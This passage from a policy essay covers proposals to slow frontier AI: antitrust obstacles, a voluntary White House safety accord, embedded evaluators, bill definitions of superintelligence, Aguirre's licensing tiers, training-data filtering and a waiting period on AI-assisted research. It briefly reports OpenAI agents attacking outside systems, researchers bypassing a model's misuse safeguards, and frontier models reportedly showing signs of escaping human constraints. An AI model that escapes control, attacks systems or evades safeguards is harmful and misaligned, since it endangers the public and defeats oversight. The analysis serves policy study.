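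His plan has three parts. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he added more specific proposals, including a limit on how quickly AI could help build stronger AI.

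Rivals were more supportive than one might expect. Garekar reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and that Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, answered that any company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without asking permission. He also called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour established companies over newer ones.

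Sacks has a point about permission, because no law forbids a single company from delaying its next model. But it might be illegal for companies to agree to slow down together so that none loses business to the others.

### When slowing down looks like a cartel

US competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. If two car makers agreed to hold back their next models for a year, customers would get worse cars and neither company would lose sales to the other. An agreement between AI companies to delay their next models looks similar, even if its purpose is safety. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

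In September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers may struggle if public statements are their only evidence, because executives can say similar things without having agreed to anything. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against private talks with rivals about the pace of development.

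Antitrust risk also applies to cooperation that wouldn't slow companies down much. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may discourage companies from testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even when the public would clearly benefit.

The government could remove this obstacle fairly easily. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for joint testing, but a binding agreement to limit the speed of development is closer to what antitrust law was written to prevent, and companies would probably want firmer protection before signing one.

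### The accord of 29 September

Trump had rejected a slowdown, but he invited the companies to the White House. On 29 September he and the leaders of six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia.

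The accord asks for four layers of supervision at companies that train and release frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

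None of the four measures restricts how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build the next one. A company could follow all four and reach superintelligence as quickly as before, if its controls worked. The accord therefore does not halt development or directly pace it, though it might slow a company down if an auditor found a serious fault and the board insisted on repairing it before training continued.

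It also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". A company that dropped its outside auditor next year would not be fined, though it would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger.

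Outside evaluation has gone further than the other voluntary efforts. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators can warn the public, but the announced terms don't let them stop a training run. They could matter more if companies later agree to slow down. The companies would need a way to detect cheating, and evaluators already working inside each one could report it without revealing trade secrets. Amodei considers placing evaluators inside companies the key step for verifying any promise about pace. So far, the arrangement covers only companies that volunteer, and none of the announced evaluators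 works inside a Chinese developer.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on one limit on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement showed that the two governments could discuss the most dangerous uses of AI while competing over chips, although it wasn't a treaty, had no inspections and required neither side to give up anything it wanted.

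A hotline for AI incidents would be another modest step. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack by the United States. A quick call could prevent retaliation, as the line set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis was meant to do. The hotline wouldn't limit what either country could build, but officials who had used it to deal with a few accidents might more readily trust each other's word about larger matters.

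China's leadership has begun to discuss the danger more openly. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. Earlier that month China's economic planning agency had said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

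The essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing would dismiss any proposal for a halt, since Chinese officials can now cite a party journal when they raise the danger. But it is not an offer to stop, and China's developers are still trying to catch up. Officials who take the essay seriously have a reason to accept inspectors in China's data centres, but the American chip rule, which took effect in the same month, also gives them reason to suspect that the United States wants inspectors there to protect its lead.

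## Is a domain-by-domain advance easier or harder to stop?

If superintelligence arrives one domain at a time, people will get more warning but find it harder to agree on when to act. Whether this makes it easier or harder to stop depends on which of the three pictures is right, because governments would have to stop something different in each.

If AI surpassed people at everything at once, governments would know what to ban, since almost any definition of superintelligence would fit such a system. They could concentrate on a few enormous training runs. But they would have to act before seeing anything very alarming, because a ban passed the month after the system appeared might come too late.

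If each domain has its own specialist system, a government could ban one that designs viruses and still allow one that prepares tax returns. Stopping the whole advance would be much harder, because no single project drives it and many specialists are cheap to train.

One training run improves an uneven generalist's mathematics, medicine and hacking together, so halting the largest runs would slow progress in all three. A government that objected only to the hacking would have to remove that skill from the model or control how people used the model. Most of the evidence so far fits this pattern of progress, so the difficulties it poses matter most.

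### Every step looks worth taking

Each step in a gradual advance is useful in itself. Anyone who wants to stop a model that diagnoses cancer better than its predecessor has to persuade patients to give up a visible benefit because of a danger that may not arise until several models later.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes a similar trap in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human* (2025). A chief executive whose rivals use AI advisers has to use one too. The advice keeps proving good, until the executive does little except approve it. Aguirre is writing about who makes decisions, and a halt to new models would let the company keep its present adviser. But people who depend on AI are likely to want the next version, and they could vote against a halt.

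A gradual advance also has no obvious moment to raise the alarm. Everyone can recognise a country's first nuclear test, but AI might surpass people in the last important field through a modest update to a model they had used for years.

On the other hand, gradual progress allows small accidents to happen before large ones. The attack by OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems helped persuade Amodei to call for slower development. If AI had gone from harmless to superhuman at everything in one step, there would have been no smaller accident to learn from.

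### What exactly would be illegal?

A hypothetical model could be better than any human at mathematics and programming but match a professional on only 40% of paid freelance projects. It would resemble the best models of late 2026, with somewhat stronger programming. The table applies four tests from recent proposals to this model.

| Proposal | Test | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The superintelligence statement of October 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
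| Sanders–Casar bill, first test | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Depends on which humans, and how broad |
| Sanders–Casar bill, second test | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Hard to know |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Number of operations used in training | Yes, if the training run was big enough |

A ban based on the statement's wording would not apply until AI had surpassed people in nearly every field. By then, AI might have been doing most of the research on its successors for years.

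*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, sets a lower bar. If "human" means an average adult, the bill's first test arguably covers models already on sale, and it is closer to the usual definition of AGI than of superintelligence. If "human" means the best expert in each field, the imaginary model might be exempt because of its failures at freelance work. The test also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach the standard, so a court might have to decide whether adding a memory or better tools counts as an easy modification.

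The second test is better suited to models with uneven abilities, because a model could be dangerous without being good at everything. One that was brilliant at hacking but bad at graphic design might still pass. But nobody can safely run the full experiment, so regulators would have to infer the result from smaller tests, and experts would disagree.

These ambiguities matter because some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). But the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Officials could therefore hold back an uneven model without deciding whether it was superintelligent.

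Counting the operations used to train a model avoids most of the argument, since a developer knows roughly how many a training run will take. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal use such a count to define advanced AI in a bill before the U.S. Congress. But the count measures a model's cost better than its danger, and it goes out of date as algorithms improve. Under their bill, a new definition couldn't take effect until Congress had passed a resolution approving it, and algorithms could easily improve again before then.

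Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed another standard on 30 November. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits. The imaginary model is far above people in mathematics and below them in freelance work, so a single limit would have to average the two. Separate limits for each field would suit it better, but someone would have to choose the fields and test the model in each one.

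### Two properties out of three

Aguirre avoids a single threshold by asking what combination of properties makes AI dangerous. *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, sets out his proposal, and the essay's *Appendixes* define three properties:

- Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks or complex actions without much human supervision.
- Generality is a wide range of uses, including tasks for which nobody deliberately trained the system, and a significant ability to learn new ones.
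- Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold is intelligent but narrow. Aguirre classifies GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor intelligent in his sense. The rules get stricter as a system combines more of these properties.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
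|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee of limited risk, including a kill switch nobody can remove |
| Above the computing caps | Banned | Banned |

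A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aguirre would make systems with all three properties very difficult to approve and very risky for their builders, rather than ban them all. He hopes companies would then wait until they knew how to control such systems.

Under Aguirre's proposed rules, the developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody had been careless. Executives and directors could be personally liable for gross negligence and face criminal charges in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing an approved auditor that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was provably safe. Judges could also order a company to stop. He wants these rules mainly because legislators could pass them quickly, and he accepts that liability is the wrong tool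 for preventing a large-scale disaster. A company can't compensate the public after a catastrophe that destroys it.

The outright ban would apply to any system that used more than 10²⁷ operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ operations a second when running. The first cap is a thousand times higher than the general limit in MIRI's draft treaty. At 40% efficiency, 100,000 H100 chips would need

10²⁷ / (100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

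to reach it, or about nine and a half months. Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips themselves. A linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly a thousand H100s at full speed, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. If the authority withheld permission, the cluster would stop. Aguirre concedes that faster chips would bring smaller and smaller clusters under this rule, and that the caps might have to fall as algorithms improved.

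Aguirre's three-part test would cover the imaginary model. The model is general and beats experts at what it does best, and companies already sell such models as agents that work alone for hours. Aguirre counts OpenAI's o3, from 2025, as strong in intelligence, so he doesn't require excellence at everything. For people who want to act early, his test has a large advantage over a ban that would apply only once AI excelled in every field. But the rules would also apply to products that many people already use, and voters dislike losing things more than they dislike never getting them.

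Some of the classifications are also disputable. Aguirre lists MuZero as strongly general, although each trained copy plays only one game, and a company's lawyers would find many similar cases.

Companies would also have to choose which property to leave out. Aguirre wants to permit highly intelligent, general systems that only answer questions. But a programmer can turn a question-answering model into an agent with a short program that feeds its answers back to it and carries out its commands. Aguirre anticipates this by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude nearly every strong general model from the category he wants to permit.

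### Putting the specialists back together

Aguirre expects people to get nearly everything they want from AI without building AGI. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, he argues that physicists and doctors need better tools rather than artificial colleagues, though he admits cures would take longer. Developers could also combine narrow systems into a broad one, while people monitor how the parts work together. No part would be close to AGI, and only the whole would be both general and highly capable. Drexler's AI services would form such a system.

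The human supervisor is the weak point, because supervision takes time and costs money. Someone could write a program that divides a job among specialist systems and passes results from one to the next without any human involvement. The combination would have all three properties even if each part had only one or two.

Aguirre's computing caps don't reliably prevent a company from building a collection of specialists that is superhuman in many fields. He counts all the computation that could have affected an answer, including the training of every model involved and of any larger model whose answers it learned from. Suppose a company trains 100 specialists with 10²⁵ operations each. An answer that drew on all of them would reach the cap of 10²⁷. But if a dispatcher sends each question to a single specialist, only that specialist's training and the dispatcher's own computation count. The total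 could then be close to a hundredth of the cap, although the collection might be superhuman in 100 fields. Regulators would have to look at what the collection could do, which means judging its generality and autonomy again.

### Can a general model stay ignorant of one field?

A government might prefer to allow general models but limit what they can do in a few dangerous fields, such as the design of biological weapons. The simplest method is to remove text about those fields from the training data.

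Filtering dangerous material out of training data can weaken a model in one domain while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters on text from which they had removed dangerous biology. The models did about as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered text. They were also much harder to teach the missing material later than models whose safeguards were added after training. Anthropic researchers reported a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Filtering cut a model's advantage over guessing by about a third on questions about weapons of mass destruction, and barely affected its other scores.

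But O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. An agent with internet access can look up much of what its developer left out. The experiments also used models far smaller than frontier models, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

Filtering suits fields whose danger lies in specific facts, but hacking relies mostly on ordinary programming skills. A developer can't remove the ability to hack without ruining the model for the customers who pay most. Anthropic instead tried to block dangerous requests to Fable 5, and Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards within days. Parekh reports that by the end of November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.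 A problem in one field can therefore delay a broad model's release for every other field, including medicine and accounting.

AI research is even harder to separate from other domains. A model that is good at it could help someone build a specialist model that the law forbids, and could speed up progress in fields that regulators had not thought to restrict, so if a government could slow only one domain, AI research would be the obvious choice.

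### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei proposed a brake of this kind on 30 November. After a company trained a significantly more capable frontier model, the law would bar it for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure on AI companies to keep up with one another and satisfy investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. Staff can use a new model for safety and security work from the first day.

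The wait limits how often AI can feed back into its own development. If each model helps to build the next, each generation must take at least as long as the wait. That allows at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. In an intelligence explosion, the wait would matter more with each generation. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

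It would delay progress by much less than its length suggests, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the wait is w days and research goes s times faster with the new model. Each generation then loses

w × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. If s is 1.5, a 60-day wait costs 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström assumed instead that all progress stops during the wait. Even so, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, got only 84 days from six 14-day waits, and he thinks that six generations may be too many.

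More detailed estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, who works there, gives medians for two milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate that delay.

| Milestone | Source | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
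|---|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The estimates agree partly because they share a source, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. He also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Still, four months is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

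Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Although this is longer than a 14-day wait, Lifland's model suggests that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because research continues in the meantime. On these estimates, restricting what AI may do inside the company slows progress more than postponing one training run does.

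### What a waiting period leaves out

A hospital or law firm could use a new model on the day of its release, so the wait wouldn't directly slow AI's arrival in other fields. It would slow progress in those fields later, by delaying the next models. Human researchers could keep working, and companies could keep buying chips.

The restricted field also has blurred boundaries. Amodei notes that companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as making chip calculations more efficient and writing code to filter data. Both help to build the next model, and an engineer could do either for several reasons at once. A company could also try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, so that no version is "significantly" more capable than the last. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests comparing each version with the last model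 that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. The wait would begin when the developer sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights.

California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill based on this idea, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. It combines a waiting period with a limit on the share of a company's computing power that can go to frontier AI research, but leaves both numbers blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they found serious gaps. The bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms improve so fast that a new model below that size can probably outperform older, larger models that have completed the waiting period, so companies could do their research with small models. They could also benefit from start-ups that used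 the newest models without waiting, if they got access to the results.

Rivals abroad are another limit. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of the American lead if China did nothing similar. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.
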